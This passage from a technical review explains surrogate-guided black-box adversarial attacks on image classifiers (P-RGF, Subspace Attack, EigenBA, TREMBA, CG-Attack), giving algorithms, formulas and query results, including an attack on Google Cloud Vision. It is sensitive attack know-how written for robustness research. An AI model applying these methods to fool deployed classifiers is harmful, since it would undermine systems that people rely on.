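P-RGF can also use the data-dependent prior, by drawing the random part of each direction from tiled images instead of from the full space. Cheng and colleagues used 50 by 50 tiles in three colour channels, or d = 7,500 dimensions. Let A be the cosine between the true gradient and its projection onto the tiled images. The attacker estimates A much as they estimate the gradient's length, using slopes along random tiled directions. The surrogate should then stand alone when

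α² ≥ A²(2q−1)/d

With 50 directions this means α ≥ 0.115·A, compared with 0.0192 for the full space. If A were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.057, three times as high, because the random search would reach a higher similarity on its own (0.081·A, or 0.041 in this case). A surrogate with α = 0.03 would then be one part of a mixture instead of being used alone. The threshold rises for any A above about one sixth, which is also the point at which tiling starts to help RGF.

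### Results on undefended models

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate throughout. The ℓ2 perturbation budget was 16.4 for Inception-v3, and queries were capped at 10,000. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
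| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Gradient averaging | 97.9%, 735 | 99.7%, 320 | 99.5%, 250 |
| Bandit, both priors | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| RGF with tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF with tiles, λ* | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

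RGF and P-RGF with λ* have almost equal success rates, so their query counts are comparable. Using the surrogate reduces the number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. A large reduction is unsurprising on ResNet-50, which is a smaller network from the same family as the surrogate, but the reduction is nearly as large on VGG-16, which has a quite different design.

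Most of the benefit depends on adapting λ. On Inception-v3, a fixed λ of 0.05 saves only 22% of queries, partly because an attacker with a fixed λ below 1 takes all 50 samples at every step, even when the surrogate alone would be enough. A fixed λ of 0.5 is worse, and once the surrogate's agreement with the true gradient has declined, it can do worse than using no surrogate. In the worked example, at α = 0.005, it would produce an estimate with a similarity of 0.0057, less than half of what RGF achieves. Under the ℓ∞ norm with a budget of 0.05, a fixed λ of 0.5 reduced the success rate on Inception-v3 from 94.4% to 85.4%. With λ*, the success rate was 93.8%, and the mean number of queries fell from 1,565 to 979.

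Without tiles, gradient averaging matches or slightly beats P-RGF on all three targets. So how the samples are biased seems to matter less than knowing α.

Cheng and colleagues call the image prior orthogonal to the surrogate because adding tiles reduces the query count further, but the savings partly overlap. On Inception-v3, tiles alone reduce RGF's mean query count by 30% and the surrogate alone reduces it by 43%. If these savings were independent, the combination would need about 520 queries, but it needed 649, possibly because the surrogate's gradient already has some of the smoothness that tiles impose. On VGG-16, the bandit attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged 278 queries, compared with 331 for P-RGF without tiles, but it failed on 5.1% of the images, while P-RGF failed on only 0.4%.

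### Guided evolutionary strategies

Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, arrived independently at a similar kind of biased sampling, for optimisation problems where the true gradient is unavailable but a flawed substitute exists. They keep the last k surrogate gradients and draw Gaussian directions with covariance proportional to

(w/D)·I + ((1−w)/k)·UUᵀ

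where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the stored gradients. A weight w of 1 gives an ordinary random search, and a weight of 0 confines the search to the stored gradients. Each step uses one pair of queries, at opposite points.

They found that the best w is almost always 0 or 1. A mixture is best only if the cosine between the true gradient and its projection onto the stored gradients lies between √(k/D) and √((k+4)/(D+4)). For one stored gradient at ImageNet size, this range is narrow, from 0.0019 to 0.0043. The P-RGF formula is consistent with this result, since its two thresholds coincide when q = 1 and it never mixes. The range in the worked example is much wider, up to 0.0192, because that example takes 50 samples per step.

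Maheswaranathan and colleagues left estimating the agreement to future work and set w to ½ in every experiment. On random quadratic functions with a deliberately biased gradient, the loss first fell quickly along the surrogate and then more slowly, as in ordinary random search. They ran no attacks on classifiers. With a single stored gradient, w = ½ gives nearly the same bias as λ = 0.5, the weakest setting in the P-RGF tests. But those tests took 50 samples per step rather than one pair, so they don't show that ½ was a bad choice for the original problems.

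### A better direction for targeted attacks

P-RGF can use any direction as v. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) looked for one that works in targeted attacks, where ordinary transfer is weak. They trained small auxiliary networks on the surrogate's internal layers. Each network estimates the probability that the activity in its layer comes from an image of a given class. The attacker changes the image so that it resembles the chosen class at up to five internal layers and in the surrogate's final scores. An extra term in the objective pushes the internal activity away from that of the original image.

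In their test the attacker takes ten steps using the surrogate alone, then five more with P-RGF, using the new direction as v. For comparison they used a momentum-based transfer attack that looks only at the surrogate's final scores. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted success rates were:

| Queries | DenseNet-121, final scores only | DenseNet-121, internal layers | MobileNet-v2, final scores only | MobileNet-v2, internal layers |
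|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 70.5% | 2.1% | 35.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% | 56.8% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 92.9% | 12.3% | 85.5% |

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the new direction is a much better prior. But much of the gap on DenseNet-121 exists before the first query, and the images on which the attack has not yet succeeded may be closer to the target class when the queries begin. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the starting image, they would have had to run plain RGF, or P-RGF with the other direction, from the same starting images. The evidence that the queries themselves help is stronger on MobileNet-v2, where they raised the success rate by more than 60 points.

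### Using the surrogate's loss as the prior

A surrogate's gradient describes its loss only near the current image, but the attacker can compute that loss at any image within the perturbation budget without querying the target. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's whole loss function. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of an unknown function from the points measured so far and uses it to choose the next point. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every point. Before any measurements, the prediction is normally zero everywhere.

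Their attack, P-BO, starts from the surrogate's loss f′ instead, multiplied by a weight λ. After some queries the predicted loss at an image x is

μ(x) = λf′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

The vectors y and y′ list the target's and the surrogate's losses at the images queried so far. The vector k(x) holds the correlations that the Gaussian process assumes between x and those images, and the matrix K holds the correlations among the images. The Gaussian process therefore only has to learn the difference between the target's loss and the surrogate's weighted loss. The attacker next queries the image that maximises the prediction plus three times the uncertainty. It finds that image by taking gradient steps on the Gaussian process and the surrogate, which requires no queries.

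The weight λ matters for much the same reason as in P-RGF. The paper proves a bound on how far the attack falls short of the best possible loss, and the bound is proportional to the size of f − λf′. With λ = 1, the surrogate improves the bound only if f − f′ is smaller than f. For two linear functions whose gradients have length 1, that requires a cosine similarity α above ½, far more than different ImageNet models usually have. The best λ for these functions is α, so a useless surrogate gets no weight. Since f is unknown, the attacker fits λ to the queries made so far by maximum likelihood.

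On CIFAR-10, Cheng, Miao and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images under the ℓ∞ norm, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a limit of 1,000 queries and a wide residual network as the surrogate. Against a ResNet-50, P-BO succeeded on every image with a mean of 15 queries. Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate averaged 83 queries and succeeded on 99.6% of images, while P-RGF averaged 55 and succeeded on 98.4%. P-BO begins with ten random queries and its median was 11, so on at least half of the images it succeeded by the first query that the surrogate helped to choose. That query resembles an ordinary transfer attack, so the low query count is due in large part to how well adversarial examples transfer between these CIFAR-10 models.

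On ImageNet, a harder test, the researchers used 1,000 images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and again a cap of 1,000 queries. They tested the gradient-averaging version of P-RGF with five directions per step.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| RGF | 54.5%, 260 | 44.2%, 269 |
| P-RGF | 72.9%, 186 | 52.7%, 222 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 89.2%, 169 | 77.5%, 219 |
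| P-BO, λ = 1 | 60.8%, 186 | 43.9%, 223 |
| P-BO, fitted λ | 91.4%, 115 | 83.6%, 189 |

Giving the surrogate full weight reduced the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 to 60.8%, from 89.2% without a surrogate. With the fitted weight, the surrogate improved the attack instead. After five iterations, the fitted weight averaged about 0.4 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.8 on CIFAR-10. It was even lower for ViT-B/16, a transformer, which differs more from the surrogate in architecture than the two convolutional targets do.

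P-BO clearly beats P-RGF in this table, largely because it replaces gradient estimation with Bayesian optimisation. If each failure on Inception-v3 counts as 1,000 queries, the mean is about 407 for P-RGF, 259 for Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate and 191 for P-BO, so the switch to Bayesian optimisation accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement. In a lower-dimensional search, Bayesian optimisation alone succeeded on 94.1% of the images with a mean of 104 queries, and adding the surrogate raised the success rate to 94.4% and lowered the mean to 81.

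## Searching the span of several surrogates' gradients (Subspace Attack)

P-RGF uses one surrogate gradient at a time and relies on random directions for the rest of the space. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) replaces the random directions with the gradients of several surrogates. The attacker computes these gradients locally and queries the target only to measure how much its loss changes along each direction.

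### Random subspaces and surrogate gradients

Yan and colleagues first tested how many dimensions an attack needs. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they drew m random perpendicular directions in the 3,072-dimensional image space and ran the bandit attack using only combinations of them. The attack targeted a wide residual network (WRN) and was limited to 2,000 queries per image. Raising m above 500 barely changed the failure rate or query counts. With m = 2,000, the attack failed on about 10% of the images, roughly the same as in the full space.

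They took this as evidence that the attack problem has fewer dimensions than the image, but geometry predicts a similar result for any gradient. A random subspace of m dimensions contains, on average, m/D of the gradient's squared length. If q is well below m, q random directions inside the subspace recover about q/m of that share, or q/D of the whole, the same as in the full space. A random subspace therefore saves no queries. It also does little harm at m = 500, because the part of the gradient inside it still has a cosine of about 0.40 with the whole gradient, and an ordinary classifier is vulnerable to much less accurate directions.

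To save queries, the attacker needs a subspace that contains more of the target's gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would. If the surrogates' gradients are perpendicular, as those of different ImageNet models nearly are, the squares of their cosines with the target's gradient add up. Five surrogates with a cosine of 0.1 each would span a subspace containing 5% of the gradient's squared length, so the gradient would have a cosine of 0.22 with its projection onto that subspace. A random subspace would need about 154 dimensions to contain as much.

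To test this idea on the WRN, Yan and colleagues collected nine surrogates (an AlexNet, four VGG networks and four ResNets) and added their gradients to the search one by one, starting with the deepest network. They compared each set with an equal number of random directions. The surrogate gradients gave much lower failure rates and left less of the target's gradient outside the subspace. Nine random directions would contain only 0.3% of the target gradient's squared length.

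### The algorithm

Running every surrogate at every step would take a lot of computation and memory, so Subspace Attack uses one surrogate per step. Like the bandit attack, it keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient, starting at zero.

1. Pick a surrogate at random, switch off a random share p of its units, and compute the gradient u of its loss at the current image.
2. Form g + τu and g − τu, where τ is a small number, and scale both to length 1. Call the results g₊ and g₋.
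3. Query the target a distance δ along each, and correct the estimate:

 Δ = u·[f(x + δg₊) − f(x + δg₋)] / (τδ)

 g ← g + ρΔ

 where ρ is a learning rate.
4. Move the image along the signs of g, staying within the budget:

 x ← Π(x + η·sign(g))

5. Increase p slightly and repeat until the target misclassifies the image.

The two queries in step 3 test whether turning the estimate towards u raises the target's loss. If it lowers the loss, Δ points away from u, so a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way is still useful. At the first step g is zero, so the image moves along the signs of u or their opposites. This is an ordinary transfer step, except that the attacker has checked its direction on the target. Later steps combine gradients from different surrogates, each weighted by its measured effect.

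Using one surrogate at a time works almost as well as using all of them at once. In a test with five surrogates against the WRN, Yan and colleagues also computed all five gradients at every step and searched along random combinations of them. This took a mean of 389 queries, compared with 392 for one gradient per step, and the failure rate was 0.3% in both cases. Computing all five gradients took much longer to run.

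### New directions from dropout

The gradients of a few surrogates span only a few dimensions, and the target's gradient may lie mostly outside them. Training more surrogates takes a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues tried adding random vectors to the search instead, but this did not help much.

Dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at each training step, worked better. A network with some units missing can still classify images reasonably well, so its gradient should still carry information about the image. Each random choice of units gives a different gradient, so one surrogate can supply many directions. In ResNets, Yan and colleagues also skipped whole blocks of layers at random. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) had already used dropout throughout a trained model to turn it into a large pool of different networks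 for transfer attacks.

The share of units dropped from the surrogates starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step, reaching its maximum of 50% after 45 steps, or 90 queries. The attack therefore uses nearly intact surrogates on easy images and increasingly varied directions on difficult ones. With five surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, the attack failed on 9.6% of images without dropout and on 0.3% with it. The bandit attack, which needs no surrogate, failed on 1.2%, so without dropout the surrogates would have made the attack less reliable.

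Dropout also makes the number of surrogates much less important. With dropout, a single VGG-19 surrogate averaged 400 queries and failed on 6 of 1,000 images, while all five surrogates together averaged 392 queries and failed on 3.

### Results under the ℓ∞ norm

Yan and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The surrogates were an AlexNet and four VGG networks for CIFAR-10, and three ResNets for ImageNet. Each cell gives the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks, followed by the failure rate.

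| Target | NES | Bandit, both priors | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 1,882, 1,300, 3.5% | 713, 266, 1.2% | 392, 60, 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 1,032, 800, 0.0% | 373, 128, 0.0% | 250, 58, 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 1,571, 1,300, 5.1% | 1,160, 610, 1.2% | 555, 184, 0.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1,427, 800, 19.3% | 887, 222, 4.2% | 462, 96, 1.1% |
| ImageNet, PNAS-Net | 2,182, 1,300, 38.5% | 1,437, 552, 12.1% | 680, 160, 4.2% |
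| ImageNet, SENet | 1,759, 900, 17.9% | 1,055, 300, 6.4% | 456, 66, 1.9% |

(The bandit attack used tiles only on ImageNet, because they brought no gain on CIFAR-10.)

Against Inception-v3, Subspace Attack needed about half as many queries as the bandit attack on average and failed about a quarter as often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means are about 570 for Subspace Attack and 1,270 for the bandit attack. Subspace Attack also worked on GDAS and PNAS-Net, whose architectures came from automated search and look quite different from the surrogates'. On GDAS, it reduced mean queries by only 33%, the smallest reduction in the table.

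The median fell by more than the mean on every target. Against the WRN, the median fell by 77% and the mean by 45%. The surrogates evidently make most images very quick to attack but help less with the difficult ones, which dominate the mean.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 50,000 queries, the savings were smaller. The bandit attack did worse than NES at its original learning rate, so Yan and colleagues lowered the rate from 100 to 1 for both it and Subspace Attack. Against the WRN, Subspace Attack then averaged 4,360 queries (median 690) with 4.4% failures, and the bandit attack averaged 5,003 (median 1,510) with 6.3%. On ImageNet, targeted Subspace Attack failed on 0.8% of images and averaged 7,695 queries.

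Yan and colleagues tested Subspace Attack under the ℓ2 norm on a small seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. It averaged 69 queries for a targeted attack, compared with 206 for the bandit attack, and both succeeded on every image. The low counts partly reflect a generous perturbation budget of 4.6, enough to change every number in the image by 0.083, or about 21 steps on the 0–255 scale. In ℓ2 tests on ImageNet, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found Subspace Attack slower than the bandit attack when they adapted its settings and gave it a single surrogate (*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*).

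### Surrogates trained on other data

Most tests of surrogate-based attacks train the surrogate on the same data as the target. An outsider attacking a commercial classifier is unlikely to have that data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that researchers overestimate how well attacks transfer when they have access to the target's training data and know how many classes the target has.

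Yan and colleagues removed the first of these advantages in all the ℓ∞ comparisons above. For ImageNet, they trained the surrogates on 75,000 images from the validation set and an auxiliary dataset, none of which had been used to train the targets. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-10.1, which consists of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. To measure the effect of using so little data, they trained the same five surrogates on larger sets and attacked the WRN again. Each cell below lists mean queries, median queries and failures.

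| Surrogates' training images | No dropout | Dropout up to 20% | Dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, same as the target's | 59, 12, 1.4% | 77, 14, 0.2% | 111, 14, 0.2% |
| 10,000, disjoint | 239, 16, 3.2% | 174, 20, 0.7% | 212, 22, 0.3% |
| 2,000, disjoint | 519, 48, 9.6% | 380, 62, 0.9% | 392, 60, 0.3% |

With dropout up to 50% and each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the mean query counts are about 130, 240 and 420. An attacker with 2,000 images of their own needs about three times as many queries as one with the target's training set, but about half as many as the bandit attack, which averages about 820 when failures are counted the same way.

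Much of the need for extra queries comes from the size of the training set. Both smaller sets are disjoint from the target's data, and going from 2,000 to 10,000 images nearly halves the mean number of queries. Without a disjoint set of 50,000 images, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from sharing the target's training images. The surrogates were also trained on similar images with the same ten classes as the target, which makes the test easier than attacking an unfamiliar commercial system.

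For surrogates trained on the target's training data, the table shows that dropout nearly doubles the mean number of queries over successful attacks, from 59 to 111. This is because their gradients are already good without it. But dropout also reduces failures from 14 images to two.

*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) tested surrogates trained on classes different from those of the attacked images. Its attack uses only the target model's top label and tries directions from random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients. With five surrogates trained on 100 other ImageNet classes, the median ℓ2 size of an untargeted perturbation after 10,000 queries was 0.98, compared with 4.30 for random directions without a surrogate. With four standard ImageNet surrogates it was 0.57, although those also had more varied architectures.

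### Directions from a surrogate's internal representation (EigenBA)

Subspace Attack needs the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which requires a score for the image's correct class. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2020) removed this requirement in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*. Their attack, EigenBA, uses only the surrogate's internal representation of the image, so the surrogate can have different classes from the target or no classification layer.

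Let h(x) be the representation, a list of 512 numbers in the surrogates they used. The Jacobian J is a matrix with 512 rows, each of which is the gradient of one of those numbers with respect to the image. Zhou and colleagues assume that the target's probability for the correct class is some unknown function of the same 512 numbers. By the chain rule, its gradient is then

∇p = Jᵀw

where w is the gradient of the unknown function with respect to the representation. The attacker can compute J but has to learn about w from queries.

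The slope of the target's probability along a unit vector q is (Jq)·w. If every direction of w is equally likely, the average squared slope is proportional to ‖Jq‖². The best first direction is therefore the one that changes the surrogate's representation most for a given size of ℓ2 perturbation. Each later direction does the same among those whose effects on the representation are perpendicular to the effects of all earlier ones. These are the right singular vectors of J, in decreasing order of their singular values. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no other set of K directions with perpendicular effects on the representation gives a larger expected change in the target's probability for the same size of perturbation.

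The attacker then tries these directions in order, using SimBA's add-or-subtract search. On ImageNet, the attacker tries the top 100 before recomputing J at the new image. Each decomposition took about two seconds, even after Zhou and colleagues cut J from 150,528 columns to 37,632 by averaging neighbouring pixels.

With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the target, both trained on ImageNet, untargeted EigenBA averaged 383 queries over successful attacks. SimBA with cosine waves averaged 804, and both succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 images. The comparison slightly favours EigenBA, which took steps twice as long and made larger perturbations (3.62 against 3.10 in ℓ2 norm). A better control is a version of SimBA that picks one of the 512 numbers at random and steps along its gradient. With EigenBA's step length and almost the same perturbation size, this version averaged 675 queries,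 so choosing the singular vectors instead reduced the average by about 43%.

The next table covers surrogates with the same classes as the target and surrogates with different ones. It gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over all images, counting each failure as the full query limit. The limits were 10,000 queries for ImageNet, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for WebVision, a collection of images from the web.

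| ResNet-18 surrogate trained on | Target | SimBA, cosine waves | Random representation gradients | EigenBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 933, 98.6% | 843, 98.2% | 518, 98.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Inception-v3 | 2,169, 93.5% | 1,733, 91.4% | 1,356, 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 436, 99.4% | 135, 99.7% | 99, 99.8% |
| ImageNet | WebVision ResNet-50 | 1,068, 95.7% | 1,375, 87.4% | 861, 95.8% |

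The surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes differ from CIFAR-10's ten, reduced queries by more than three quarters. On WebVision the reduction was only 19%, and random representation gradients did worse there than using no surrogate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the two CIFAR datasets being more closely related. They did not compare EigenBA with P-RGF or Subspace Attack, and they expected those two methods to be more efficient whenever the surrogate and the target have the same classes.

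Another of their experiments shows how much EigenBA loses by ignoring the surrogate's scores. They used the CIFAR-10 target itself as the surrogate, and the attack still averaged 88 queries, although an attacker with the full network could have computed the perturbation without any. They then set random parameters in the surrogate to zero. With 30% zeroed, the attack averaged 195 queries, still well below the 440 that SimBA needed with cosine waves. At 40%, it averaged 382 but made larger perturbations than SimBA, and at 50% it needed 700 queries and failed on 7.9% of the images.

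## Searching a generator's embedding (TREMBA)

Subspace Attack and EigenBA compute new surrogate directions for every image they attack. An attacker can instead do most of the surrogate computation in advance by training a generator, a network that turns an image directly into an adversarial perturbation. TREMBA, from Huang and Zhang's *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* (2019), first trains the generator to fool a surrogate, then uses queries to adjust a short vector inside the generator until its output fools the target.

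### Training the generator

The generator has two halves. The encoder compresses the image x into a short vector z = Enc(x), called the embedding, and the decoder expands the embedding into a perturbation

δ = ε·tanh(Dec(z))

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the ℓ∞ budget ε. For a 224-by-224 image, the embedding has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers, about a hundredth of the image's 150,528.

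Let Fⱼ be the surrogate's score for class j, before the scores become probabilities, and let y be the correct class. For untargeted attacks, training minimises the average over many images of

L = max( F_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} Fⱼ(x + δ), −κ )

The difference inside the brackets is the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It turns negative once the surrogate misclassifies the image, but the loss keeps falling until the difference reaches −κ. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200, so training continues to push the surrogate toward more confident mistakes, which are more likely to transfer to other models. For a targeted attack, the difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score.

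### Searching the embedding

The attacker starts at z = Enc(x), so the first query tests the generator's own output, as in an ordinary transfer attack. If the target still classifies the image correctly, the attacker runs NES on the embedding. They draw b Gaussian vectors ωₖ of the same length as z, query the target once for each, and update

z ← z − (η/(bσ)) Σₖ ωₖ·L(z + σωₖ)

Here L(z) is the same loss, computed from the target's scores for the image x + ε·tanh(Dec(z)). The surrogate plays no further part.

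Huang and Zhang use 20 queries per update. By the formula for RGF, a gradient estimate from 20 random directions has a cosine of about 0.11 with the true gradient in the 1,568-dimensional embedding, compared with 0.012 in the full image space. But the more accurate estimate helps only if the decoder can produce perturbations that affect the target.

AutoZOOM, an attack from 2018, also searches the embedding of an autoencoder, but its developers trained the network only to reconstruct images. The training loss contains no classifier, so training does not steer the decoder towards changes that alter a classification. The resulting perturbations have the structure of images, but in Huang and Zhang's tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers they worked worse than plain NES on pixels. Shrinking the embedding to 512 numbers reduced AutoZOOM's untargeted success rate on ImageNet from about 95% to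 between 64% and 72%.

Huang and Zhang also argue that a generator is a better prior than a surrogate's gradient, which may reflect peculiarities of the surrogate near a single image. A generator is trained to fool the surrogate on thousands of images, which favours patterns that work widely. When they trained generators for particular target classes, the perturbations showed recognisable features of those classes, such as fish scales for a tench and feathers for birds. Other classifiers of the same objects probably rely on similar features, so these patterns should transfer better than the noise-like perturbations from PGD. The targeted results below support this, although the pictures alone don't establish it.

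### Results on ImageNet

Huang and Zhang randomly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49,000 for training the generators and 1,000 for testing the attacks. They used VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as the surrogate. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and a limit of 50,000 queries.

The table gives success rates and mean queries for two of the four targets. The surrogates include a network closely related to VGG-19 but none closely related to DenseNet-121. The targeted attacks aim at the class "tench". In a "transferred start", the attacker begins from an adversarial example made on the surrogates with PGD. The mean query counts include a penalty for attacks that fail more often than the best one.

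| Attack | Untargeted, VGG-19 | Untargeted, DenseNet-121 | Targeted, VGG-19 | Targeted, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100%, 924 | 100%, 1,235 | 94.9%, 12,283 | 95.7%, 12,538 |
| NES, transferred start | 100%, 441 | 100%, 838 | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.6%, 8,627 |
| AutoZOOM | 94.2%, 5,184 | 94.6%, 4,567 | 25.8%, 40,195 | 32.0%, 37,628 |
| P-RGF | 100%, 277 | 100%, 709 | 96.1%, 6,951 | 91.8%, 11,563 |
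| P-RGF, transferred start | 100%, 130 | 99.2%, 806 | 98.1%, 2,262 | 94.7%, 7,263 |
| TREMBA | 100%, 88 | 100%, 172 | 98.5%, 853 | 98.5%, 1,124 |

TREMBA's advantage is largest in targeted attacks, where ordinary transfer is weakest. It is also larger on DenseNet-121 than on VGG-19. In targeted attacks, P-RGF with a transferred start needs about 2.7 times as many queries as TREMBA on VGG-19 and 6.5 times as many on DenseNet-121. This fits the claim that the generator's patterns depend less on the particular surrogate.

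The gap in the untargeted comparison is smaller than it appears in the table. P-RGF with a transferred start averaged 806 queries, but about half of that average comes from the penalty for a few failures. Using 50 queries per update instead of 20 removed the failures and lowered the average to 427, while TREMBA's best setting averaged 150. A combinatorial optimisation attack that uses no surrogate averaged 569 queries on the same target.

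These tests also don't separate the search from its starting point. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, untargeted TREMBA averaged only 8 queries on VGG-19 and on MobileNetV2. Since each update takes 20 queries, the attack must have succeeded on the first query for more than 60% of the images, before any search. Running NES over pixels, starting from the generator's first output, would measure what the embedding adds, but Huang and Zhang's comparisons start from PGD or single-step examples. The search matters more in targeted attacks, which took TREMBA about 40 to 60 updates on average.

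### The Google Cloud Vision test

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service, using 10 images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 500 queries. An attack succeeded if it changed the top label. TREMBA succeeded on nine images and averaged 8 queries. NES succeeded on seven, with or without a transferred start. P-RGF succeeded on five, or six with a transferred start, and AutoZOOM succeeded on two.

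Ten images are too few to rank attacks that differ by two or three successes. The low query count is also weak evidence about the search. If the averages include the same penalty as on ImageNet, P-RGF with a transferred start used one query for each of its six successes, and at most three of TREMBA's nine successes needed any search. The test is better evidence that the perturbations transfer to a commercial service. But changing the top label is an easy goal, because the service returns several labels and more than one may be correct. Huang and Zhang note this problem. In their example, a photograph of a shark, they judge the labels after the TREMBA attack to be definitely wrong, but not those after NES with a transferred start.

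### The cost of training

Training a generator uses no queries, but it takes a lot of computation. Huang and Zhang trained for 500 passes over the training images. On ImageNet this comes to 24.5 million examples, each of which goes through the generator and all four surrogates. The trained generator works on new images and new targets without further training. It also works with other perturbation budgets, because ε only scales the decoder's output. A generator trained for a budget of 0.031 still beat the other attacks at 0.02 and 0.04.

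Targeted attacks require much more training because each target class needs its own generator, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators. Huang and Zhang trained generators for six classes, all animals. They suggest training a single generator that takes the target class as an additional input, but leave this to future work.

### Learning a distribution of perturbations (CG-Attack)

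TREMBA can reach only the perturbations that its decoder can produce. If none of them fools the target, more queries don't help. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CG-Attack, which avoids this limit by learning a probability distribution over perturbations and adjusting it to the target.

The distribution comes from a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from a more complicated distribution through a series of invertible steps. In CG-Attack the flow also takes the image x as an input, so each image has its own distribution of perturbations:

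δ = g(z; x, φ), with z = μ + σ⊙z₀

The vector z₀ is standard Gaussian noise, μ and σ set the noise's centre and spread, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The parameters φ determine how the network turns noise into a perturbation. Because every step is invertible, the attacker can also compute the probability the flow assigns to any perturbation.

Feng and colleagues draw random perturbations within the budget and measure the surrogates' loss on them, because a large collection of finished adversarial examples would take a long time to make. The loss is zero if the perturbation succeeds and otherwise equals the correct class's lead. They define a desired distribution whose log-probability is this loss multiplied by a negative constant. They then train the flow to match it by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

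The attack on the target keeps φ fixed and adjusts μ and σ for each image, starting from the μ learned on the surrogates. It does this with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples a batch of candidates, ranks them by the target's loss and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. The search covers only low-frequency cosine waves.

Adjusting μ and σ lets the attacker move away from perturbations that fooled the surrogates but not the target. If the attacker transferred the whole distribution and left it fixed, the target's answers would not affect later samples, and a misleading surrogate would produce poor samples throughout the attack. Since the flow is invertible, every low-frequency perturbation corresponds to some z, so the attacker can reach all of them. Relearning φ as well would be more flexible, but the network has far too many parameters to fit with a few hundred queries.

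This approach assumes that flows trained on different classifiers end up with a similar φ. Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 in the supplement to the published version. They trained a flow on three classifiers, drew one perturbation per image and tried it on a fourth classifier. These perturbations fooled the fourth classifier on 74.9% to 92.1% of images, depending on the target. This shows that the complete distributions are similar when the classifiers share their training data, but the test doesn't isolate φ and provides little evidence about unfamiliar targets.

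### CG-Attack's results

In the main tests, Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images from each dataset and a limit of 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, untargeted CG-Attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images against each of the four target models. The median query count was one, as expected from the one-sample test. Targeted attacks towards the class "airplane" succeeded on at least 98.8% of images and averaged 651 to 861 queries, compared with 1,082 to 1,332 for TREMBA.

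They also trained surrogates on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and targets on the other five. The next table compares this harder test with the ordinary one by the mean number of queries over all images, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. The SignHunter attack uses no surrogate and searches for the signs of the gradient.

| Surrogates' classes | Attack | ResNet | DenseNet | VGG | PyramidNet |
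|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target's | SignHunter | 135 | 233 | 898 | 408 |
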